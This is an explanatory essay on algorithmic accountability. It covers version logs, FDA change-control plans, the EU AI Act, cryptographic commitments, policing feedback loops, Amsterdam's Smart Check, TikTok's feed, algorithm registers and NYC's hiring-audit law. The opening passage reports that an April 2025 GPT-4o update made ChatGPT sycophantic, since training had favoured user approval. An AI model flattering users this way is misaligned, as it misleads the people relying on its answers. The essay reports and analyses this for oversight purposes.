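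OpenAI had not announced the ChatGPT update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy both before and after the update, but the updated ChatGPT was sycophantic.

More detail might not have helped much. A note about the thumbs-up data could have made some researchers suspicious, but OpenAI's staff knew about the data and released the model anyway. Nobody could have found the flattery by reading the parameters. A plain notice that the model had changed would have been more useful, because people could have compared its answers with earlier ones straight away. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It also said it would block a release over behaviour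 problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Keeping a record of every version

Such notices are more useful if the operator also keeps the versions. A version record lists each release of a system, with its date, its parameters and settings, what changed and how it performed in tests. A decision log records the version that handled each case, the input, the result and any experiment the person was part of. With both, an investigator can take an application that a bank refused on 3 March and run it through the model the bank used that day, even if the bank replaced that model on 10 March.

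This is more complicated for chatbots because they usually choose their words partly at random. Kroll and colleagues describe a standard solution, in which a program calculates all its random choices from one starting number, called a seed. If the operator logs the seed, an investigator can repeat the choices.

The storage needed to keep every version of a system that never stops learning depends on the system's size. At two bytes per parameter, the bank's network of 2.3 million parameters takes up 4.6 megabytes, so a year of hourly copies would need about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same schedule would need about 17,500 terabytes. Its operator might save copies less often and record the updates in between.

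Logs hold personal data, so operators cannot simply publish them. They are mainly useful to the person concerned and to a regulator or court, who must also trust that the operator has not edited them. Even a perfect record of past versions does not show how the next one will behave.

### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators can set limits on the next version in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers who improve their software by retraining it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) offers them an alternative, and the August 2025 reissue keeps the same basic design. The maker submits a plan that lists the specific changes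 it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects almost as many real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points. A retrained version that detects 89 per cent in testing can go to hospitals if the test was large enough to rule out a true rate below 88 per cent.

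The maker compares each new version with the original device. If it compared each version only with the one before, five successive losses of 2 percentage points could lower the detection rate from 90 to 80 per cent without any update breaking the limit.

In a variation on the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no agreed method for testing predictions, so the maker cannot add this claim under the plan and needs a new authorisation.

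The FDA recommends that a device's labelling mention the plan, and that makers update it to include the changes they have made and the current version's performance. Public summaries should include the planned changes and the performance the device must achieve before the maker can introduce them, though makers may leave out trade secrets. This guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan may face seizure of the device or a court injunction. Hospitals therefore learn how far the software may change. This information can stay accurate through many retrainings and, unlike the video app's vague sentence, it excludes some possible changes.

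The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself or adapts differently to each hospital, and it suggests setting limits on automatic updates. But a plan protects only against failures that its tests measure. OpenAI's April update did well on the tests OpenAI had chosen, so a plan based on those tests would probably have allowed it. Choosing the right tests is easier for an alarm, which has one job, than for a chatbot that people consult about almost anything.

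### When a changed system counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act also lets companies document planned changes in advance. The provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, must first put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in that assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, and a customer who made the change takes on the provider's legal duties. For systems that keep learning after release, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment.

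The retailer in CERRE's example bought its tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If it began using the tool to choose staff for promotion, fed it their performance reviews and added analysis of video recordings, that would probably be a substantial modification. Routine retraining, a lower cut-off and a new model from the supplier are harder to classify, and much depends on which changes were foreseen in the first assessment.

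Providers therefore have a reason to cover as many future changes as they can in an assessment. A provider whose assessment covers almost any change will rarely need another, but regulators will learn little from it about what the system may become. The FDA discourages plans this broad by recommending a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test.

Assessing each system separately can also miss how a change in one affects another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them afterwards, with a more sensitive alarm for those the first rated high-risk. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, as its plan allows, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was designed around the old ratings and may now work less well. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial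 modification, and the alarm's version record would show no change.

These rules fit general-purpose chatbots poorly because the chatbots usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose to compare an update with. An update like the one to GPT-4o would not require a new assessment under this rule unless the chatbot was already part of a high-risk system. The law is also unclear about A/B tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and CERRE wants guidance on whether trials with ordinary users are exempt. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper, and companies that constantly update their products have an interest in a narrow reading of these rules.

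The high-risk rules will not apply to uses such as recruitment and credit until December 2027, so companies have time to prepare. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt. When CERRE's paper came out in June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

### Proving which rule an operator used

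A version record or an approved plan is of little use if the operator secretly runs something else. Kroll and colleagues note that American polling places have sometimes used updated voting software instead of the version officials had certified. They add that even when a rule is fully public, people can still wonder whether the operator applied it to them. They propose that operators prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the operators made every decision under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently. Operators can use cryptography to prove this even if the rule stays secret.

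A bank could do it as follows:

1. Before considering any applications, the bank saves its lending rule P as a file. It combines the file with a random key k and puts both through a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters. It publishes the result, A = H(P, k), in a newspaper. This string is a cryptographic commitment. In practice, nobody can work out the rule from A, and the bank cannot find a different rule and key that would produce the same A.
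2. When someone applies, the bank makes similar commitments to her data, B = H(x, k′), and to its decision, C = H(y, k″). It can give her the keys to these two so that she can check them against her own records.
3. The bank produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C, or P(x) = y. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. A saleswoman, for instance, could prove that she had paid enough tax without disclosing her prices.
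4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the bank to hand over the rule and its key. The court puts them through the hash function and checks that the result matches the string in the newspaper.

Suppose the committed rule gives an applicant 625 points, five more than she needs, but a manager wants to refuse her. The bank cannot produce a valid proof that the rule led to a refusal. It also cannot write a special rule for her afterwards, because A was in the newspaper before she applied.

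The method also shows the public when an algorithm has changed, without revealing how. A bank that retrained its model each quarter, for example, would have to publish a new commitment each time. If two people who applied on the same day received proofs based on different commitments, they would know that the bank was running two versions. A system that learned from every case would need a new commitment after every update, or a proof that it had followed a committed method of learning.

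Lotteries need an extra step, because an official could rerun a fair program until a friend won. For the US lottery that allocates up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the operator commit to a secret random number long before the draw and then combine it with numbers it does not control, including one from each applicant. The operator could not choose the outcome, and a court could later repeat the draw.

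None of this shows that a rule is fair. A bank that took 50 points off every woman's score could prove that it had done so consistently. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. They add that an operator could prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if she were a man. The three-factor formula would pass that test because it does not use sex, but it could still disadvantage women whom card companies had given lower credit limits. The proof would not reveal an error in an applicant's file either, though she might notice one when she checked the data in B.

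A dishonest operator could also destroy its key or commit to a meaningless file. It then couldn't open the commitment when a court asked, so the court would know something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing rule.

### Whether this works for large models

Any operator can publish a commitment, because the string is short however large the model is. The proofs are much harder to produce, because they must cover the whole calculation. This is manageable for the three-factor formula, but a small neural network requires proving millions of multiplications, and a language model requires proving billions or more for each word of an answer.

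*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* reports that similar tools run efficiently for court-approved surveillance, where judges, police and companies could use them to prove that they had followed the rules without exposing an investigation. But those proofs concern records of orders, not the workings of a large model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system for proving facts about how a company trained a model. Its developers still had to extend it beyond logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum into a probability, and to reduce the computation the proofs require. Proofs about training take more computation than proofs about a single answer because training repeats the calculation over a large set of examples. On this evidence, a lender with a simple scorecard could adopt the full scheme, but a regulator could not yet rely on it for a chatbot with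 billions of parameters.

For large models, a regulator could use commitments without the proofs. The developer would publish a commitment to each version's parameters and system prompt, and keep the files and a log. When someone complained, the regulator would check the files against the commitment and run the same input again with the logged seed. The regulator would need access to the developer's secrets and enough computing power to run the model. It might also need the same hardware, because small differences in arithmetic between machines can change the model's output. If OpenAI had been doing this in April 2025, a new commitment would have appeared when it released the update it had decided not to announce. Users would have known that ChatGPT had changed, but they would still have had to use it to find out that it had become sycophantic.

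## What does looking inside an algorithm miss about its effects?

A police force could publish its rule for allocating patrols, prove that it follows the rule, never change it, and still send officers to the wrong streets if the crime records that go into the rule are flawed. Officers might also do harm when they arrive. Ananny and Crawford therefore want investigators to look across the whole socio-technical system and not just inside the algorithm. Reading every line of the code may not reveal whom it harms, because that also depends on who supplies the data, what staff do with the results and which rules they follow.

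### A public rule and skewed records

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a year. The police send 60 per cent of their patrols to North and 40 per cent to South, perhaps because of an old belief that North is rougher. They record only the offences their patrols come across, which are 60 in North and 40 in South. Under the force's published rule, each district's share of next year's patrols equals its share of this year's records. The 60–40 split therefore repeats every year, although the districts have equal crime.

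Anyone who inspected the rule would find nothing wrong with it, because it doesn't mention race or income and its arithmetic is correct. The error comes from how the police produce the records, which reflect where officers have patrolled as well as where crime happens. To discover this, someone would have to compare the records with evidence that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

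This is a feedback loop, in which a system's results affect the data it later uses. In the example the loop preserves an old mistake, but a loop can also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose North has 110 offences a year and South has 100, and each starts with half the patrols. The police record 55 offences in North and 50 in South, so North's share of patrols rises to 52.4 per cent, which is its share of the crime. The next year, the police find more offences in North partly because they have more patrols there, so its share rises again. The ratio of North's patrols to South's grows by 10 per cent every year, which gives North 72 per cent of the patrols after ten years and 95 per cent after thirty.

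*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proves that crime-prediction software can behave like this, sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but cannot entirely remove it. If residents of both districts reported half of all offences and patrols had to find the rest, North's share of patrols would settle at about 53.6 per cent, still slightly above its share of the crime.

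Ensign also shows that police can stop the loop by adjusting the data they feed into the software, without seeing its code. In the example with equal crime, the force could divide each district's records by its number of patrols. Sixty offences from 60 patrols and 40 from 40 both come to one offence per patrol, so the districts would get equal shares. This correction requires knowing where the patrols went.

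### Following a decision from beginning to end

An investigator who looked only inside the patrol system would ask for its code, weights and data. One who looked across it would also find out how offences get into the records, which ones never do, and who can overrule the software. She would watch what officers do in the districts it selects and compare the results with those of the method it replaced. She would follow the system for several years, because one year's records would look normal.

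Researchers can do some of this by simulation. *FairSense* (2025) models a police force that sends extra officers to the 50 places where software predicts the most crime the next day. The simulated officers are more likely to discover incidents near those places, and the discoveries feed later predictions. The researchers measure how much more unevenly the force treats different districts as time passes. They cite a survey by the US National Institute of Justice in which over 70 per cent of police agencies reported using predictive crime maps.

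Amnesty International looked beyond the code when it investigated Denmark's welfare algorithms between May 2022 and April 2024. Its researchers explain in an article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that they began with desk research and drew on earlier work by journalists and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. But one contractor, NNIT, cited confidentiality and gave them no further details of its contracts. This kind of investigation still depends on disclosure, and it needs it from more organisations than a review of the code does.

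### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the worst harm came from what officials did to people they suspected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) traces the policy to the 1980s and 1990s, when benefit fraud became a prominent political issue and the government toughened enforcement and penalties. The tax authorities applied this harsh regime to the childcare benefits scheme when it began in 2005. In 2013 they added a partly self-learning algorithm, the risk classification model, to identify applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate information.

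The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The 35,000 figure covers the whole scandal, so the model may not have flagged all of these parents.

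An inspector with access to the model could have found out which facts raised a parent's score, and whether nationality or something closely related to it was among them. This would have been valuable, since the public did not learn about the algorithm until 2019. But a risk score does not by itself put anyone into debt, and a milder tax office could have responded to the same score with a letter asking for a missing receipt. If officials had instead chosen parents at random, migrants would presumably have made up a smaller share of those they investigated, but the parents they chose would have faced the same penalties. An inspector could have seen this only by reading the enforcement policy, which was older than the model.

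### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could fairly use an algorithm to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation, and in 2019 it began designing a model called Smart Check. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher proportion of applications with errors.

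The city was unusually open about the project. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city supplied them immediately, whereas Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. Lighthouse published the results in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

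The model was also easy to read, because the city had chosen an explainable boosting machine, like the one in the heart-attack study. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age.

The model's weak point was the 3,400 past investigations it learned from. City staff had labelled over half of these cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Someone reading the finished model could see that having a certain number of addresses raised an applicant's score, but not whether such applicants had made more errors or had merely aroused more suspicion.

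When the city tested the first version in 2022, the results depended on how it measured fairness. Lighthouse gives these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
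| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against foreigners. The last row suggests the opposite, because a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. Lighthouse points out that if two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure increases it on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It could not have made this choice by reading the model, because the choice depends on which mistakes people think are worst.

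To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases in which applicants with non-Western nationality had made errors and more to those in which Western applicants had, and did the reverse for cases without errors. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the city had not checked the effect on full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Lighthouse found that they were now at a greater disadvantage.

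In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

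Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to the model's training data. Over half the people in those cases needed investigating, so the model's cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, because 1,600 applications divided by sex or nationality form fairly small groups. Nobody had foreseen the reversal from the model, although its builders, Deloitte and the journalists could all read it. The city discovered the reversal by using the model on new applicants and checking the results.

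The public description of Smart Check is still wrong. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picks out applications better than staff do. The city had reason to believe both claims before the pilot. It last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink ended the project. The entry now marks the model as out of use, but it still contains both claims and includes no results from the pilot.

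### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

In the TikTok case, investigators started with the algorithm's effects. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced that it had preliminarily found the company in breach of the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

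Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design to analyse about 20,000 videos. One clip about what somebody eats in a day is harmless to most people, but the officials believe that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer's mental health.

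The loop resembles the one in the patrol example, because people can only watch what the feed shows them. Suppose an app divides its clips between diets and everything else according to how long a viewer has watched each. She starts with equal numbers of both and watches each diet clip for 10 per cent longer than each of the others. The ratio of diet clips to other clips grows as it did for the two districts, so after ten rounds 72 per cent of her clips are about diets. TikTok's system is far more complicated, but an app can narrow a feed this way without any rule that favours diets.

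An inspector with access to TikTok's ranking weights could have seen how much viewing time counts. The European Commission believes it counts for more than a viewer's request to see less of something, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). But the weights would not show whether the recommended videos harm anyone, because that depends on who is watching. The same videos might be useful to a dietitian and dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder.

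The code might also include a safeguard that some users never receive. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from about 10 per cent of users as a control group. Someone who found the safeguard in the code could wrongly conclude that it protected everyone.

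One official said that the Commission's tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". But the Commission did have some disclosure, because it had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot adapt to them, which makes its findings harder for outsiders to check.

TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how the platform is built, according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The company also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Looking inside the algorithm could help settle part of this dispute, such as whether viewing time really outweighs a press of the "not interested" button, but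 it could not settle whether the feed makes people ill.

### Who has to look, and how far

Looking at the whole system could become an excuse for holding nobody responsible. In the childcare scandal, the model's builders could blame the tax office's penalties, the tax office could blame the politicians who demanded toughness, and the politicians could blame the voters. The inquiry also has no obvious end, since someone studying patrols might move on to housing, schools and unemployment, which all affect crime, and never reach a finding. By contrast, code has a known owner, and an inspection of it can be finished.

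Risk and impact assessments answer much of this objection because they require an organisation to work out whom its system might harm and what it will do to prevent that. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform itself to assess how the design of its recommender system influences certain risks to society. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. TikTok therefore cannot pass the duty on to its users or video creators, but it has to investigate only its own contribution to teenage unhappiness, not every cause. This fits Kroll's view that operators are responsible for judging whether a system is suitable for the setting in which they use it.

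The organisation still decides what its own assessment covers, and it may decide badly. In its 2025 report, TikTok gives a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a broad category that includes long sessions, comparison with others and repetitive feeds. It rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium. Isola objects that the evidence for this rating includes figures on videos removed for breaking the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. TikTok's main safeguard against repetition deals with videos that break no rules, so removal figures cannot show whether a viewer still gets a fifth clip on the same theme. TikTok does not say in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

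Amsterdam went further in its checks, but people assessing how to build a model safely can easily take for granted that it should be built. The city carried out a data protection impact assessment and a separate human rights assessment, and consulted a 15-member Participation Council that included people on benefits. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age, but it opposed using the algorithm at all. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city went ahead with the pilot.

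Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, doubts that technical corrections can prevent discrimination without attention to its deeper causes. She adds that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If she is right, even the most careful assessment that ends before a system goes into use will miss some of the harm.

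Amsterdam's pilot did better in this respect because the city had decided beforehand to measure whether the model treated groups fairly and whether it chose cases better than caseworkers did. When the model failed on both, the project's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it, but a named official had the authority to stop the pilot and did. The Commission could ask TikTok for something similar, such as an hourly limit on the weight-loss clips a teenager sees, with regular tests of whether the feed stays within it.

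But stopping the model did not end the unfairness. The city went back to using caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It has promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

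## Who uses disclosed information, and does disclosure change conduct?

Amsterdam's register entry on Smart Check is outdated, as anyone can see by comparing it with the published results of the pilot. Either nobody has made that comparison or nobody has persuaded the city to correct the entry.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that disclosure creates accountability only if there is a critical audience, meaning people who are able and motivated to examine the algorithm. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions that the British government made open-source so that anyone could check it. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results, apparently because a model that anyone could inspect seemed more credible. If they were right,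 openness reduced scrutiny of the model, but this was only their impression, and there was no closed version to compare it with.

Expert readers may share the builders' assumptions. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British government pensions model Pensim2, used the same kind of simulation itself. That made it well qualified to review the model but unlikely to ask whether that kind of simulation was the right choice. Even one of Pensim2's developers, who worked with its parameters, had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them.

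A critical audience can be small. For Smart Check, it was a few journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Most disclosed algorithms never attract such attention, and governments have tried several ways of getting information to people who might use it.

### What public registers leave out

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms an organisation uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86 per cent of the systems are for the government's own staff. The entries usually describe what a system can do and how it will save time. They rarely mention what training staff receive, how staff should deal with errors, or how free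 they are to disregard the system. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, flags travellers as possible security risks. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry has almost no information on what officers do with a flag. A traveller who read the entry could not tell whether an officer may ignore the flag or must send her for further screening.

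The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to summarize visa files. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers who rely on it may not read the full application. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. Whether or not that is why it is missing, a department that defines AI narrowly can keep a controversial system off the list. New York City has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report their own AI tools, as City & State (2026) noted in covering a state audit.

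Das and colleagues studied what departments wrote, not what their staff did, so some departments may train people well without mentioning it. The register was also useful to the researchers, who could, for example, count 46 systems supplied by Microsoft and use that figure to question the government's talk of "sovereign AI".

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested a Dutch city's register on eight people whose work involves questioning the government: four city employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. They chose the entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. Working mainly from the register, they mapped the people and procedures around Avola, then asked six of the participants to mark what was missing.

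The register listed "Yes" as the answer to whether the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and human rights, but it did not give the findings. Participants could not tell who had carried out the assessments or whether they covered the current version. The city let the researchers read the human rights assessment. Staff had answered the form's question about how the city measured errors by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Because the city did not track error rates, it might handle each complaint separately and never notice that the same fault had harmed many people.

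An ombudsman's employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The employee wanted to know how Avola affected people, but the entry described how the system worked. The eight participants had the skill and motivation that Kemper and Kolkman look for, but they could not judge Avola from its entry. A discussion of one program by eight people cannot establish how well registers work in general. De Troya and colleagues recommend involving ombudsmen, journalists and researchers more in designing registers, since most consultation so far has been with the general public.

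A register may improve an organisation's conduct even if no outsider reads it. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registers can have a "disciplinary effect" because staff have to list their algorithms, identify the risks and check that safeguards are in place. If this happens often, Kemper and Kolkman underestimate what disclosure can do without an audience. The Avola assessment suggests a limit to the effect, though, because staff had to answer a question about errors but did not have to count any.

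### What visa applicants have to guess

Ananny and Crawford object that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret information themselves. This objection applies especially to people who need a decision from the government. Canada uses a system to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. It can automatically find straightforward applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse anyone. Officers also check all applicants for other problems, such as security concerns.

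The immigration department has published an impact assessment of the system and a review by the National Research Council. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The reviewers praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain, a choice Rudin would presumably approve of. However, the impact assessment gives little detail about which facts the tree uses or how it defines complexity. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and the department has not published much of the supporting material, such as its bias tests.

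Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 160 of the posts (5 per cent) concerned this type of visa. One described a friend who had reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and whose transit visa Canada had refused because his finances were "insufficient". Other people asked whether a US visa would speed up an application or whether a family should apply together. They also used each other's cases to predict how long they would wait. The official estimate had risen from around 210 days to over 390, but one applicant reported getting an answer after 270.

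Much of this confusion may have nothing to do with the algorithm, since officers make the refusals. People who post on Reddit may also be unusually worried or have unusual cases. Still, the department could explain its model to expert reviewers while applicants were asking strangers how much money to show in their bank accounts. A counterfactual explanation, stating how much money would have been enough, would have helped the man with the layover more than either official document.

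Guesswork can also harm other people. Das and colleagues suggest that applicants who copy what seems to have worked for others may misrepresent their own circumstances. Officers would then have to check more carefully, and later applicants would wait longer.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies on individual choice. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid biased tools, but its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad audit results, which would push employers towards fairer software.

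In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether applicants could find this information. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because the law lets them decide whether it applies to them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not. The law covers a tool if, for example, the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor. If two companies used the same software, the law could therefore require an audit only from the one that relied on it more. When a student found nothing, the employer might have had no such tool, judged its tool exempt, hidden its report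 or ignored the law. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

An employer whose audit shows bias has a reason not to publish it. The fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while publishing it could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the published results were favourable, as one would expect if employers were withholding the unfavourable ones.

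At the rate the students found audits, someone applying to 40 employers could spend 20 hours looking for them and find about two. The reports did not explain enough to help her decide whether to apply. If she objected to the tool, the employer would not have to assess her another way unless another law required it, for instance because of a disability. Otherwise she could only withdraw. She also could not check whether an employer without a tool would treat her more fairly, because no law requires companies to publish how biased their human recruiters are.

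The city could have made up for some of this by looking for violations itself, but it relied on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

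The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An employer that posted nothing was therefore harder to catch than one that posted a flawed audit, which officials could criticise. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and plans to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

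The law did change some conduct. One company told Wright and colleagues that it avoided using its tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, although it used them elsewhere. Another had taken down an audit that showed low scores for two groups, and did not reply to the researchers. Neither case shows whether applicants now face less discrimination, and Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design makes this impossible to establish.

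### Whether Instagram's disclosures agree

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders more information to use, because it requires large platforms to make overlapping disclosures in several places. Platforms must publish regular reports on how they moderate content and send the reasons for each moderation decision to a public EU database, and the two sources should broadly agree.

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, checked this for Instagram. They compared the number of accounts the company reported closing with the number in the database for the same periods:

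| Instagram's report | Closures in the report | Closures in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

In the second and third periods, millions of closures were missing from the database. In the fourth, the database had over 5 million more closures than the report. The first report is a poor basis for comparison because the database opened only in September 2023.

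The figures in the reports are also hard to interpret. In the first report, Instagram counted 76.3 million removals but listed only 4.9 million under specific categories and put the rest under "other violations". The second report added a category for spam, which made up 29.6 million of 37.0 million removals, so spam may account for much of the first report's "other violations". By the fourth report, total removals had fallen to 6.8 million, and Instagram gave no reason. A reader cannot tell whether users posted less forbidden material, the company removed less of it, or staff changed how they counted.

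These discrepancies do not show that Instagram deliberately gave false figures. The reports refer to account "terminations" and the database to "restrictions", which may not mean quite the same thing. The company also acknowledged in its risk assessment that its reporting systems did not always match the EU's templates. But a regulator who wanted to know how many accounts Instagram had closed could not rely on either source without asking the company to explain the difference.

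Sekwenz and colleagues could find the problem only because they had two disclosures to compare. Job applicants in New York had no second source to check when an employer disclosed nothing. The comparison also required legal knowledge and the ability to work with millions of records, and the researchers could not demand a correction. They recommend that platforms treat such discrepancies as risks in their own assessments, so that auditors and the Commission would see the explanation.

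### Restaurant grades

Disclosure has a better record in some other fields. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined disclosure policies on subjects from company accounts to toxic pollution, and found that they work when the information becomes part of people's ordinary decisions. Users have to receive the information when they are making a choice, understand it and act on it. The organisation that disclosed it then has to notice their response and have a reason to improve.

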